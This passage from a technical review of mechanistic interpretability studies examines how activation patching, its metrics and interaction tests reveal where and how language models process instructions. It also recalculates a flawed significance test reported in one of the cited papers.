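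A patch that damages the model can also raise the fraction. In the invented example, the fraction is 0.5 for both the damaging patch and the transfer patch. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the receiving run usually gives its own answer a high score, so a patch that disrupts the model tends to lower that score and narrow the gap. They recommend checking each answer's score separately. In the example, the damaging patch lowers "hotter" by 5 and "cold" by 1, whereas the transfer patch raises "cold".

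The fraction can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, so it is not a percentage of the mechanism found. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out that part of a model can have a larger logit difference than the whole model. The fraction is also unstable when the model fails the donor task and answers both prompts in much the same way, because the denominator is then close to zero and a tiny change can look like a full recovery.

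Flip rates are easy to interpret but don't show partial effects. If a patch closes 45% of the gap for every adjective, and the model needs 50% to change its answer, the flip rate is zero. The 0.30 rule filters out some kinds of damage. With it, patching in random vectors of matching length flipped only about 2% of answers in Thavarasa and Sukumar's main test. But the rule still counts a case where "cold" has a probability of 0.16, "hotter" 0.14 and "dog" 0.70, even though the model would answer "dog". It can also reject real effects in open-ended tasks, where "cool" and "warmer" may take probability from the two labels even before any patch. Researchers should therefore check how much probability the labels have in the unpatched runs.

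Probability, another common measure, shows whether a rise in a logit is specific to the answer. But the same change in a logit can have very different effects on the probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

The choice between probability and logit difference can change which components a researcher finds. Zhang and Nanda tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences in which John gives something to Mary and the model has to supply "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads directly raise the score of the correct name and others directly lower it. Zhang and Nanda looked for two of the heads that lower it by patching between sentences with the names exchanged. They found both with logit difference but only one with probability.

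## Where in the model the instruction takes effect

Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested whether models process instructions eagerly, summarising the task by the full stop, or just in time, working out the task only at the query or later.

The two hypotheses make different predictions about pasting the full stop's activation into a prompt that has no instruction. If the model summarises the instruction early, the activation should make the correct answer more likely. If the model processes the instruction just in time, the activation should have little effect, because the model still needs the instruction's words, which are missing. But a model could do both, so a positive result would not rule out just-in-time processing.

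### Pasting the full stop's activation before a bare query

Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran this restore test on the 1B and 7B versions of OLMo 2. They replaced the filler's vector at one layer with the full stop's vector from the same layer, and averaged the gain in the correct answer's reciprocal rank over 100 queries.

The table shows the average gain from patching the best single layer, with layers numbered from 0. The researchers published only the ten best patches of one or two layers for each model and task. When all ten cover two layers, the table instead gives the largest gain a single-layer patch could have produced.

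| Model | Antonym | Comparative | Colour | Ability to fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B base | 0.14 (layer 1) | 0.08 (layer 1) | 0.11 (layer 6) | at most 0.05 |
| 1B SFT | 0.14 (layer 3) | 0.08 (layer 0) | at most 0.08 | at most 0.02 |
| 1B DPO | 0.11 (layer 3) | 0.07 (layer 0) | at most 0.07 | at most 0.01 |
| 7B base | at most 0.07 | at most 0.10 | 0.00 (layers 5 and 6) | 0.01 (layer 0) |
| 7B SFT | at most 0.06 | 0.12 (layer 8) | 0.00 (layer 6) | 0.02 (layer 0) |
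| 7B DPO | at most 0.07 | 0.11 (layer 8) | at most 0.01 | 0.02 (layer 0) |

Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the models process instructions eagerly. The adjective tasks provide the best evidence for this. A single vector from roughly the first quarter of the model raised the correct answer's rank, even though the prompt contained no instruction. The evidence from the animal tasks is less convincing. For colour, patching layer 6 produced a gain of 0.11 in the 1B base model, but no patch of one or two layers produced a gain of more than 0.02 in any 7B model.

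In the 1B SFT model, patching layer 0 raised the antonym's reciprocal rank by 0.13, almost as much as patching layer 3. This is hard to explain by a summary of the task stored in the full stop's vector, because at layer 0 that vector has gone through at most one round of attention. The vector may have picked up a trace of the word "antonym", which later layers then process at the filler's position. Or the patch may help mainly because it makes the meaningless filler look like a full stop. Patching in the full stop from an unrelated sentence would test the second explanation.

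Bigoulaeva and colleagues may have patched the wrong token in the flying task. The instruction has two sentences, and they patched at the full stop after the second, "Print 'yes' or 'no'." In a separate analysis of the 1B models, they traced paths from each token to the output by following each head's strongest attention link, then counted the paths that on their own put the correct answer among the top 100 tokens. In most tasks, more of these paths started at the last instruction token than at any other. In the flying task, most often they started at the first full stop, where the question about flight is already complete. The researchers take this as further evidence of eager processing. Repeating the patch at the first full stop would show whether the vector there works better.

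The effect was also weak on most of the BIG-Bench tasks. In judging whether a reply means yes or no, patching one or two layers produced a gain of no more than 0.01 in any of the six models. In recognising sarcasm, patching layer 10 produced a gain of 0.10 in the 7B SFT model, but no patch produced any gain in the 1B SFT model.

The full stop often contains something that helps with the task. But the gains don't show how much of the instruction's effect the patch restores, since measuring that would require the answer's reciprocal rank with the whole instruction in place. They also don't show that the model relies on the full stop in an ordinary run, when it can still attend to the word "antonym".

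### A search for the layer where execution begins

Pola and Balasubramanian looked for the depth at which a model stops reading an instruction and starts carrying it out. Their prompts put the content first, then the instruction, then a fixed request for a one-word answer. They used three tasks:

| Task | Content | Instruction keyword | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value | A record with the fields "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" | glyph / fruit | sigma / orange |
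| Quote attribution | Jack suggests going to the park, and Ben suggests the river | park / river | jack / ben |
| Letter selection | The word "moonlight" | first / last | m / t |

The two prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens and differ only in the keyword. Two-step versions combine two of the tasks so that the second depends on the result of the first. In one, the record contains "color: indigo" and "animal: camel", and the model must find the value of the chosen field and return its first letter. Changing the keyword from "color" to "animal" changes the answer from "i" to "c". In another, the model must work out who wanted to go to a certain place and then look up that person's pet.

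The researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the keyword's activations with those from the partner prompt, one layer at a time, and calculated the flip rate for each layer.

In all three models, the flip rate was high in the early layers and later fell to nearly zero. To find where it fell, Pola and Balasubramanian fitted a step with one break. For each possible break k, they took the mean flip rate on either side, m1 and m2, and chose the k that minimised:

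sum over l ≤ k of (f(l) − m1)² + sum over l > k of (f(l) − m2)²

Here f(l) is the flip rate at layer l, and each side must contain at least two layers. The paper calls layer k the onset of instruction following. Its depth varied between tasks and models but was about the same for two-step prompts as for simple ones.

They also patched the last token of the prompt in the 8B model. This had almost no effect before the onset and began to change answers soon after it, but the highest flip rates were lower than for the keyword. Patching the content tokens changed no answers, because their activations are identical in both prompts.

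Pola and Balasubramanian conclude that the model has taken in the instruction by the onset layer, and that later layers carry it out without returning to the keyword.

### What the drop in the flip rate means

For any model that can do the task, the architecture makes the flip-rate curve start high and end at zero, so only its shape in between is informative. Before the first layer, replacing the keyword's vector is the same as replacing the word, so the answer will change whenever the model can answer the partner prompt. After the last layer, the keyword's vector cannot affect the answer, because the model predicts the answer from the final token's vector alone.

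The fitting method cannot show that the drop is sudden, because it always returns a break. Suppose the flip rate fell steadily over eight layers, from 0.8 to 0.1 in steps of 0.1. The best fit would still put the onset at the fourth layer, with a mean of 0.65 before the break and 0.25 after it. Researchers could check whether the drop is sudden by comparing this fit with a straight line and repeating both fits on random subsets of the prompts.

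Even if the drop were sudden, execution could start before or after it. Suppose that attention heads in layer 12 copy "fruit" from the keyword to a later token. Patching the keyword after layer 12 would then have no effect, so the flip rate would drop at this transfer even if the model did not look up the value of "fruit" until layer 20. Execution could also start before the drop, because the keyword comes after the content and heads at the keyword's position could fetch "orange" from the record straight away. The patch would then copy the answer itself, and we could not detect this from the flip rate because the donor and receiving prompts contain the same record.

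The two-step prompts do not show whether the onset marks the transfer of the keyword. Their keywords affect only the first step, and the second step is the same in both prompts, so patching cannot trace it. If the onset does mark the transfer, there is no reason to expect adding another step to move the onset.

The earlier *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) avoided the problem of shared content by taking the last token's activation from a prompt with one story and question and pasting it into a prompt with a different story and question. If the donor prompt's question is about the city and the receiving prompt's story is about Bob in Paris, the model may still answer the receiving prompt's question, give the city from the donor's story, or answer "Paris". Only "Paris" shows that the activation carried the donor's question without its answer.

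In Pythia-2.8b, an older open model, patches before layer 13 left the answer unchanged, and patches after layer 27 made the model give the donor's answer. With patches at layers 15 and 16, the model answered the donor's question about the receiving story as accurately as it normally answers questions. The researchers extended the experiment to 18 models and 15 tasks. In 98 of the 106 combinations where the model could do the task, with the best patch, the correct answer to the donor's question had at least 70% of its usual probability.

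Accuracy on the transferred question jumped from zero to its normal level between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor suggest that the model had already done much of the processing at the question's own tokens, and that accuracy jumped when the result of that processing reached the last token. The same explanation would also fit Pola and Balasubramanian's finding that patches at the last token began to work soon after patches at the keyword stopped working.

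### Conditional rules

Thavarasa and Sukumar provide more direct evidence that a patch can stop working because the information has moved. Their prompts call for "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise, and they also patched the number's token. In Gemma-3-4B, this changed the answer most often at layers 14 and 15, with flip rates of 0.83 and 0.75. By layer 20, the rate was zero and the last token carried the result of the comparison. From layer 23, the last token carried the answer word.

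In the curve for the number's token, the flip rate dropped after the model had begun to process the number and before it had selected the answer. A researcher using only that curve might have mistaken the layer of the drop for the start of execution.

The researchers repeated the last-token experiment with three models and six languages. The table gives the range of layers across languages, again counting from 0. The answer stage begins at the first layer where a donor with the same test result but a different answer word changes at least 90% of answers.

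| Model | Number of layers | Selected layer for the test result | Answer word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 21–22 | from 23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 27–28 | from 29–35, depending on the language |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 23–27 | from 30 |

To count as carrying the test result, a layer had to meet two conditions. A donor with a different test result but the same answer word had to change at least 60% of answers, and a donor with the same test result but a different answer word could change no more than 20%. The selected layer met both in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language. The exception was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, which reached 57% on the first condition at the selected layer but passed at an earlier layer. In Gemma-3-4B, the researchers found similar layers for tests that used other thresholds, asked whether a number belonged to a set, or asked whether a letter was a vowel.

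Thavarasa and Sukumar could not completely rule out that these layers carry the number itself instead of the test result. Their evidence favours the test result, because replacing only the direction associated with it closed 67% of the logit gap, compared with 3% for a random direction. They say that a patch between rules with different thresholds would settle the question, but they did not run one. For example, the donor prompt could ask whether 6 is greater than 7, and the receiving prompt whether 8 is greater than 5. The answer should change from "dog" to "cat" if the layers carry the result "no", but stay "dog" if they carry the number 6, because 6 is greater than 5.

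The last stage depends heavily on the particular answer words. At the layer where the answer word first appeared, the researchers trained a small set of directions to switch "dog" and "cat". Patching these directions switched the two words on every test item in all three models, but switched "fox" and "owl" at most 1.3% of the time. In Gemma-3-4B, the same directions still switched "dog" and "cat" at least 97% of the time when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese. Similarly, a late patch that turns "hotter" into "cold" in an adjective prompt could carry information about only those two words, rather than about antonyms in general.

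These experiments are about applying a rule to a number, which has to happen after the number appears. They don't test whether the model summarises the rule before then.

### Task vectors that form just before the answer

The strongest evidence for just-in-time processing comes from tasks taught by examples. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion. Each prompt contained a series of questions and answers, marked "Q:" and "A:", and ended with a new question followed by "A:". In the antonym task, for example, the answer to "true" was "false".

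The researchers saved the activation at the final colon of a prompt with examples and used it to replace the activation at the final colon of a prompt without examples. The two prompts had different queries, so the activation could not simply supply the answer. For most of the 14 simple tasks, this made the model perform the task, and activations from prompts with more examples worked better. Two counting tasks were exceptions in the Gemma models. Even when it came from a prompt with 32 examples, the activation recovered less than half the accuracy that the examples themselves gave.

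Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with other tokens that appear in every prompt: "Q", the colon after it, the line break and "A". They pasted each activation over the same token in the prompt without examples and searched for the best layer each time. The model's accuracy stayed close to zero in most tasks. But linear probes could identify the task almost perfectly from all these tokens, and they remained accurate among nine tasks that shared a vocabulary. The tokens therefore all carried information about the task, but pasting in the activations from most of them did not make the model perform it.

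The models also seemed to prepare each later task only just before doing it. In one prompt, each question contained several items with a different task for each, so that "upper, Greece, artists" called for "lower, Athens, artistes". Pasting in the activation from the final colon usually led the model to complete only the first task. When the researchers instead replaced the activation at the comma before a later item in the answer with one from the matching comma in the donor prompt, that item was correct 20% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. When they used the colon's activation at the same comma, the item was correct at most 0.4% of the time.

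These results seem to conflict with the eager processing that Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe. In Li and colleagues' prompts, the closest equivalent to the full stop is the colon after the last "Q", which comes after all the examples but before the query. Pasting its activation over the same colon rarely worked, but pasting it over the final colon partly restored some tasks. So the models had usable information about the task before the query, but it had little effect unless the researchers moved it to the token that produces the answer.

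The two studies also measure success differently. Li and colleagues counted only exact matches with the expected answer, while Bigoulaeva and colleagues used reciprocal rank. Moving the correct answer from tenth place to second raises its reciprocal rank by 0.4, but the model still gives a wrong answer. An early activation could therefore produce the gains that Bigoulaeva and colleagues report and still score close to zero on exact matches. And a set of examples has no point at which the task is fully stated, so a model may be less likely to summarise it at one particular token.

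### How the order of the prompt affects the result

The same model can also use different methods depending on whether the question or the list comes first. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to pick an item from a list, such as the only fruit. When the question came after the list, they found 79 attention heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the matching items. Each head's query vector (unrelated to the queries in a task pair) determines which earlier tokens it attends to. Copying these vectors from a prompt asking for a fruit into one asking for a vehicle made the model choose the fruit in the new list 86% of the time.

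When the question came before the list, the same patch had almost no effect. The researchers suspected that the model was now checking each item as it appeared and marking the ones that matched. To test this, they replaced the items' activations with ones from prompts that asked other questions, so that the only marked item answered neither the donor's question nor the receiving prompt's. The model still chose that item, as long as the accompanying patch at the end of the prompt was in the early or middle layers.

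Sen Sharma and colleagues call this eager evaluation. It goes further than the eager processing of Bigoulaeva and colleagues because the model applies the question to each item before the prompt ends, whereas a summary at the full stop only prepares the task. The two methods can also operate together, since query vectors from question-first prompts still worked 40% of the time in question-last prompts.

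In the adjective prompts, the instruction comes first, so the model can process "hot" as an adjective whose antonym it has to produce. Pola and Balasubramanian's prompts put the record first, so the record's activations cannot depend on which field the instruction specifies, and the model has to combine the record and the instruction at the keyword or later. The depth at which it does so may therefore be weak evidence of when the model processes an instruction that comes before its query.

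### Where the findings agree

Once we allow for these differences, the studies are compatible with a single sequence. In the early layers, information about the task is at the instruction's own tokens, such as the keyword or the full stop. By the middle layers, the necessary information has reached the token that produces the answer, and later layers turn it into a word. In Variengien and Winsor's experiments, the last token carried the question at roughly 40% to 80% of the model's depth. Thavarasa and Sukumar's test results are in the same range, and Li and colleagues' activations usually worked best in the middle layers.

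Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar shift when comparing training stages of two models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Fine-tuning had changed their judgements. From the middle layers on, copying activations from one training stage to another transferred this change when the activations came from the tokens after the text, but not when they came from the text itself.

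Eager and just-in-time processing may therefore describe different points along the same route. It remains unclear whether the model needs the summary at the full stop or can also get the task directly from the instruction's words.

A contrastive pair could help show where the instruction takes effect. Suppose the donor prompt asks for the antonym of "tall", the receiving prompt asks for the comparative of "hot", and both end in "Answer:". The researcher patches the donor's activations into the receiving prompt at the full stop, the adjective and the final colon, separately at every layer. An answer of "cold" means the patch carried the antonym task, "short" means it carried the donor's answer, and "hotter" means it did not override the original task. If patching the full stop has less effect at later layers while patching the colon has more, this would suggest that the information has moved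 from the full stop to the colon.

To test whether the model needs the full stop, the researcher could take the complete antonym prompt for "hot" and replace the full stop's activations in every layer with those from an unrelated sentence. If the model still answers "cold", it can get the task from the instruction's other tokens. Blocking attention to those tokens as well would show whether they were the source.

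## Whether the effects of separate parts add up

Researchers who patch one layer at a time usually treat each result as that layer's contribution to the answer. Those who subtract one prompt's activations from another's similarly assume that the difference is the instruction's contribution. Both interpretations depend on each part having the same effect whatever else is present.

Suppose the logit of "cold" is 1 without either of two parts, 3 with only part A, 2 with only part B, and 9 with both. Part A then adds 2 to the logit when B is absent and 7 when B is present, so A has no single contribution. An interaction term measures how far the effects are from adding up:

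interaction = M(both) − M(A only) − M(B only) + M(neither)

Here the term is 9 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 5. The effects add if the term is zero, are superadditive if it is positive, and are subadditive if it is negative.

The parts can be layers of the model or pieces of the prompt, and these need separate tests. If layers interact, patching one layer at a time may miss layers that matter only in combination. If pieces of the prompt interact, subtracting a baseline doesn't isolate the task, because the difference also depends on the rest of the prompt.

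### Patching two layers together

Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested layers by pasting the full stop's vectors from two layers at once into the filler before a bare query. They report that, for two layers i and j:

f(i and j together) ≥ f(i) + f(j)

Here f is the gain in the correct answer's reciprocal rank. They conclude that this inequality holds for all their models and tasks, so the layers interact nonlinearly even though a linear probe can tell the tasks apart. They therefore also traced paths through the model, which doesn't rely on patching.

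The table shows the first five and the tenth of the ten best patches in the 1B SFT model.

| Place | Antonym | Comparative | Colour | Ability to fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 alone: 0.14 | 0 alone: 0.08 | 3 and 13: 0.11 | 3 and 7: 0.05 |
| 2 | 3 and 14: 0.14 | 0 and 15: 0.08 | 5 and 13: 0.11 | 1 and 7: 0.03 |
| 3 | 3 and 15: 0.14 | 0 and 14: 0.07 | 3 and 12: 0.10 | 2 and 7: 0.03 |
| 4 | 0 alone: 0.13 | 4 and 6: 0.07 | 5 and 12: 0.10 | 3 and 4: 0.03 |
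| 5 | 0 and 15: 0.13 | 2 and 3: 0.06 | 0 and 13: 0.09 | 3 and 8: 0.03 |
| 10 | 0 and 13: 0.08 | 2 and 6: 0.05 | 6 and 12: 0.08 | 3 and 11: 0.02 |

For antonyms, patching layer 3 alone works as well as patching the best pair. Layers 0 and 3 are the two best single layers, but their effects are strongly subadditive. Their separate gains sum to 0.27, while patching both together does not rank in the top ten, so the joint gain is at most 0.08. In the DPO model, the exact gains are 0.10 for layer 0, 0.11 for layer 3 and 0.07 for both together.

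The ten best colour patches are all pairs, which looks more like superadditivity, but this list doesn't show whether the effect is superadditive on average. It only shows that no single layer gains more than 0.08. If layers 3 and 13 gained 0.08 each, their sum would be 0.16, well above the 0.11 for the pair.

The base models provide better evidence. In the 1B base model, patching layers 4 and 8 together raised the reciprocal rank in the flying task by 0.17, while patching any single layer raised it by at most 0.05. In the 7B base model, patching layers 0 and 11 together raised it by 0.06 on the same task, compared with 0.01 for layer 0 alone and at most 0.01 for layer 11 alone. Both pairs raised the reciprocal rank by more than the sum of their layers' separate effects.

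Adding a third layer also helped on some tasks. In the 1B SFT model, the best gain for colour rose from 0.11 with two layers to 0.18 with three, but the best gain for antonyms stayed at 0.14. In the base model, the best gain for flying rose from 0.17 to 0.22.

The effects of two patches are unlikely to add up exactly, partly because each patch replaces the filler's whole vector. When layers 0 and 3 are both patched, the layer 3 patch overwrites whatever the model has computed at the filler from the layer 0 patch. The layer 0 patch can then affect the answer only through information that reached the query's tokens from the filler before the overwrite. If overwriting were the only effect, the pair's gain would be close to that of layer 3 alone. The pair's gain is lower, which suggests that the layer 0 patch also did some harm.

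A second patch can also make the first more effective. The filler has no instruction before it, so a vector patched in at layer 3 may drift, by layer 13, from what the donor's full stop contained at that layer. Patching layer 13 as well would correct this. Superadditivity would then come partly from the missing instruction in the receiving prompt, and might not occur when the model processes a complete prompt.

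### Why reciprocal rank can create an interaction

Reciprocal rank can look superadditive or subadditive even when the effects on the logits add exactly. In this invented example, each of two patches raises the logit of "cold" by 2, the two together raise it by 4, and every competing token keeps a logit of 4.

| | Four competitors, "cold" starts at 1 | One competitor, "cold" starts at 3 |
|---|---|---|
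| Place with no patch | 5th | 2nd |
| Place with either patch | 5th | 1st |
| Place with both patches | 1st | 1st |
| Gain from each patch alone | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gain from both patches | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In the first case, neither patch alone is enough for "cold" to overtake its competitors, but the two together raise its reciprocal rank by 0.8. In the second case, either patch alone is enough, so adding the other doesn't raise the reciprocal rank further. The interaction in reciprocal rank is therefore +0.8 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, although the interaction in the logit of "cold" is zero in both.

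Logits avoid this problem, and they show one clear case of superadditivity. In the 1B base model, patching layers 6 and 14 together raised the logit of the correct colour by 1.15, while patching layer 6 alone raised it by 0.55 and layer 14 alone by at most 0.37. But this increase could include a general rise in all logits. Measuring the difference between two answers' logits would exclude such a rise.

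The flying result in the same model is harder to interpret. Patching layers 4 and 8 raised the correct answer's reciprocal rank but lowered its logit by at least 0.77, so the answer rose in rank only because the logits of competing tokens fell further. The two layers together might convey only the answer format.

The inequality is also easy to satisfy without any superadditivity, because it includes the case where both sides are equal. Both sides are 0 if neither patch changes the answer's rank, and they are equal if only one layer has an effect and the other adds nothing. The second case was probably common with the last layer. Adding layer 15 to layer 3 left the average gain for antonyms at 0.14, and adding it to layer 0 left the gain at 0.13.

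Patches that do harm can also satisfy the inequality. In the 1B base model, patching layer 3 lowered the average logit of the correct antonym by 5.42, patching layer 1 lowered it by at least 6.49, and patching both lowered it by 5.60. The inequality holds (−5.60 > −11.91) because the combined harm was less than the sum of the separate harms, but patching both layers was still slightly worse than patching layer 3 alone.

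### The significance test

To test the inequality statistically, Bigoulaeva and colleagues took the ten best patches for each model and task. For each of 100 queries, they recorded 1 if the inequality held and 0 if it did not, then ran a t-test. If p is the share of queries where it held, a one-sample t-test against a reference value m gives:

t = (p − m) / √(p(1 − p) / 99)

A test of whether the inequality holds more often than not should use m = 0.5, but the t-values printed in the February 2026 version of the paper match the formula with m = 50. The following figures are recalculated from the tables in that version.

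One printed value, for antonyms in the 7B base model with patches at layers 2 and 24, is −4,901. With p = 0.99 and m = 50, the formula gives exactly this:

(0.99 − 50) / √(0.99 × 0.01 / 99) = −49.01 / 0.01 = −4,901

With m = 0.5, t would be +49. The reference value was probably 50%, entered as 50, while the data were zeros and ones. Since a share cannot exceed 1, every comparison with 50 had to give a very large negative t-value. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the reference value were correct. With 100 queries, it could not be higher than about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁹ whatever the data. The tiny p-values in the tables are therefore not evidence for the inequality.

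The printed values still allow us to recover p. The table does this for three of the pairs in the 1B SFT model.

| Task and layers | Share of queries where the inequality held | t against 50 | t against 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, 3 and 14 | 0.88 | −1,504 | 11.6 |
| Colour, 3 and 13 | 0.84 | −1,334 | 9.2 |
| Ability to fly, 3 and 7 | 0.39 | −1,012 | −2.2 |

The inequality held for most antonym and colour queries but for fewer than half of the flying queries, so the corrected test result for flying is in the opposite direction. The average effect for flying can still be superadditive if the pair greatly improves the rank for a minority of animals.

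In the 7B DPO model, one pair of layers in the metaphor task has a printed t-value of −2,915. This corresponds to a share of 0.03, meaning the inequality failed for 97 of 100 queries, yet the table gives a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴⁶.

A t-value of minus infinity means that all 100 queries gave the same result, because the denominator is then zero. The comparative task in the 7B SFT model has this value with patches at layers 8 and 31. The average gain was 0.12 both for the pair and for layer 8 alone, so all 100 queries were most likely ties. The t-value for layers 0 and 11 in the flying task is also minus infinity, but it cannot come from ties alone, because the pair's average gain was higher than the sum of the separate gains. The inequality must therefore have held for every animal.

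The ten best patches also include single layers, each listed in the tables as a layer paired with itself. These entries do not test whether two layers interact, because the inequality becomes f(i) ≥ 2f(i), which is true only when the patch does not help.

The June 2026 revision describes the test in an appendix but prints the same t-values. In it, Bigoulaeva and colleagues still conclude that the inequality holds significantly for all models and tasks. They infer from this that superadditivity is probably a fundamental property of instruction representations that post-training only refines. The recalculated shares do not support such a general claim. Some pairs are superadditive in reciprocal rank, some are subadditive, and in many the second layer seems to add nothing.

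Replacing 50 with 0.5 would not fully repair the test. If the effects added exactly, the inequality would hold for all queries, so a share above one half can occur without superadditivity. The test also favours high values because its pairs were selected for performing best on the same queries. A better test would choose pairs using half of the queries, calculate the interaction for each query in the other half, and report the average with a confidence interval.

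### Four prompts for a persona and a task

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested whether parts of a prompt add. The prompts combine a persona with a task, as in "As Yoda, write a haiku about Monday mornings". Xu used four prompts for each combination, which statisticians call a factorial design:

| | Baseline task | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline persona** | BB | BY |
| **Persona X** | XB | XY |

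The baseline persona was "a thoughtful person", and the baseline task was to advise someone facing a difficult decision. If h is the activation at a given layer and token, the effects are:

Δ(X) = h(XB) − h(BB)

Δ(Y) = h(BY) − h(BB)

Δ(XY) = h(XY) − h(BB)

interaction = Δ(XY) − Δ(X) − Δ(Y)

This is the same interaction term as before, calculated on activations instead of scores. A single contrast between XY and BY would give Δ(X) plus the interaction, with no way to separate them.

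Xu then replaced the activation in the XY run with the value predicted by simple addition, h(BB) + Δ(X) + Δ(Y). Xu compared the model's next-token probabilities over a ten-token continuation with those of the unaltered run, using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Xu treats 0.1 as a reference value for almost unchanged output. The table gives the median over 12 combinations in Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT.

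| Where Xu replaced the activation | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 0.371 |
| First generated token | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.049 |
| Second generated token | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.060 |

Two small Qwen models showed a similar pattern, with medians between 0.016 and 0.031 in the earliest layers that Xu lists. Xu also tried 48 combinations with longer personas, such as a doctor who has practised for 25 years and listens carefully to symptoms. In Gemma, the median at layer 14 was 0.229 for the last prompt token and 0.056 for each of the two generated tokens.

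Xu concludes that persona and task add approximately in the early and middle layers, at the end of the prompt and the start of the answer. But a low divergence could also mean that the replaced activation had little influence, since later layers could attend again to the words of the persona and task in the prompt. Replacing the activation with h(BB), which contains neither the persona nor the task, would help distinguish these explanations. If this also left the output almost unchanged, the low divergence would not be evidence of addition.

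The directions of the vectors provide separate evidence. At layer 14 in Gemma, Δ(XY) had a median cosine of 0.874 with Δ(X) + Δ(Y) at the last prompt token. Because all three differences subtract the same baseline, the cosine would be 2/√12, or 0.58, even if the four activations had equal lengths and were all at right angles. The measured value is well above this, but a cosine of 0.874 still means that the interaction is at least √(1 − 0.874²) = 0.49 times as long as Δ(XY).

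Xu acknowledges that the interaction can be large even when the replacement barely changes the output. One possible reason, which Xu did not test, is that the next layer rescales each vector before using it, and this would remove some of the difference in length.

*On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision–Language Models* (2026) reports a related result for models that process images as well as text. Shi et al. extracted task vectors from worked examples and found that adding the vectors for the subtasks of a visual reasoning problem approximated the vector for the whole problem.

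### Where the sum fails in longer answers

A persona should affect a whole answer as well as its first few tokens, so Xu also looked for terms associated with each persona. For a software engineer, these included "scalability" and "single point of failure". Gemma generated 80 tokens for each of 24 combinations under four conditions, and Xu made any change at the last prompt token in layer 14.

| Condition | Answers with at least one persona word |
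|---|---|
| Full prompt, no change | 16 of 24 |
| Activation replaced by the additive prediction | 14 of 24 |
| Persona effect Δ(X) subtracted | 15 of 24 |
| Task alone, no persona text | 1 of 24 |

Xu takes the second row as confirmation that the additive prediction preserves the persona, but subtracting the persona's effect preserved it just as well. The model seems to get most of the persona words by attending to the persona text while it writes, so this test gives little information about whether the effects at the last prompt token add.

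In the last experiment, a kind of restore test, Xu removed the persona text and tried to supply its effect through activations. The receiving prompt began "As a thoughtful person", and the target was the model's output with the full persona.

| Activation pasted in at the last prompt token | Median divergence from the target |
|---|---|
| None | 3.05 |
| Real activation from the full prompt, layer 14 | 2.64 |
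| Additive prediction, layer 14 | 2.84 |
| Additive prediction, three layers | 2.81 |
| Additive prediction, nine layers | 3.01 |

The additive prediction reduced the divergence by only 7%, but the real activation, which includes any interaction, reduced it by only 13%. Interaction therefore accounts for little of the remaining divergence. The activation at one token cannot replace persona text that the model would otherwise use for every new token.

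Patching nine layers worked worse than patching one. Xu suggests that fixing the activation at so many layers stops the model from developing it normally. Something similar could happen when researchers patch the full stop at several layers.

The adjective and animal tasks avoid much of this problem because their answers are short, often a single token. The same method applied to an instruction to write a paragraph could show a strong effect on the first word and almost none on the rest.

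### Why an instruction and its query cannot always add

Xu's personas and tasks are both parts of the instruction. The more basic combination in a contrastive pair is of instruction and query, and for some pairs the effects of the instruction and the query on the answer cannot simply add up.

The two yes-or-no questions about animals are an example. A butterfly can fly but does not eat meat, and a wolf eats meat but cannot fly. Let D be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and suppose that D is a contribution q from the question plus a contribution a from the animal. To answer all four prompts correctly, the model needs:

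q(fly) + a(butterfly) > 0

q(meat) + a(wolf) > 0

q(fly) + a(wolf) < 0

q(meat) + a(butterfly) < 0

Adding the first two lines gives a positive total for the four contributions, but adding the last two gives a negative value for the same total. No values can satisfy both, so a model that answers all four prompts correctly must do more than add separate contributions from the question and the animal.

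By contrast, a model could in principle answer both prompts in the adjective pair correctly by adding the separate effects of the instruction and the query. The query "hot" could raise the scores of both "cold" and "hotter", while the antonym instruction could raise the scores of plain adjectives and the comparative instruction those of comparatives. The yes-or-no pair is therefore more useful for finding where a model combines an instruction with its query.

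Xu's four-prompt design would suit this purpose. At the full stop, the interaction between question and animal is zero in every layer because the animal comes later. At the final token it can be larger, but its size alone would not show whether it matters. For the prompt asking whether a butterfly can fly, a researcher could replace the final token's activation with the additive prediction:

h(fly, wolf) + h(meat, butterfly) − h(meat, wolf)

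If the patch is applied in an early layer, the model might still answer "yes", because it can work out the combination again from the earlier tokens. The final token may start to depend on the combination at the first layer where the patch changes the answer to "no". The researcher would need to repeat the test with many animals and in the other three cells of the design, since a patch that only favoured "no" would also change this answer.

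## Whether different instructions use shared or separate components

A model might use the same attention heads and MLPs for the antonym and comparative tasks, with different information passing through them, or it might use different ones for each task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues propose a combination in which the same early-layer components build an instruction vector, the activation at the last instruction token that carries the task to later computation. In their account, this vector then determines which later-layer components process the query, so they call instruction vectors circuit selectors.

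Their evidence comes from tracing paths through the model.

### How path tracing works

A path is a route from one token's starting vector to the final logits. In each layer, it either stays at its current token or moves to a later one through an attention head, then goes through the MLP or around it. OLMo 2 1B has 16 heads per layer, so a path has (16 + 1) × 2 = 34 options in each layer.

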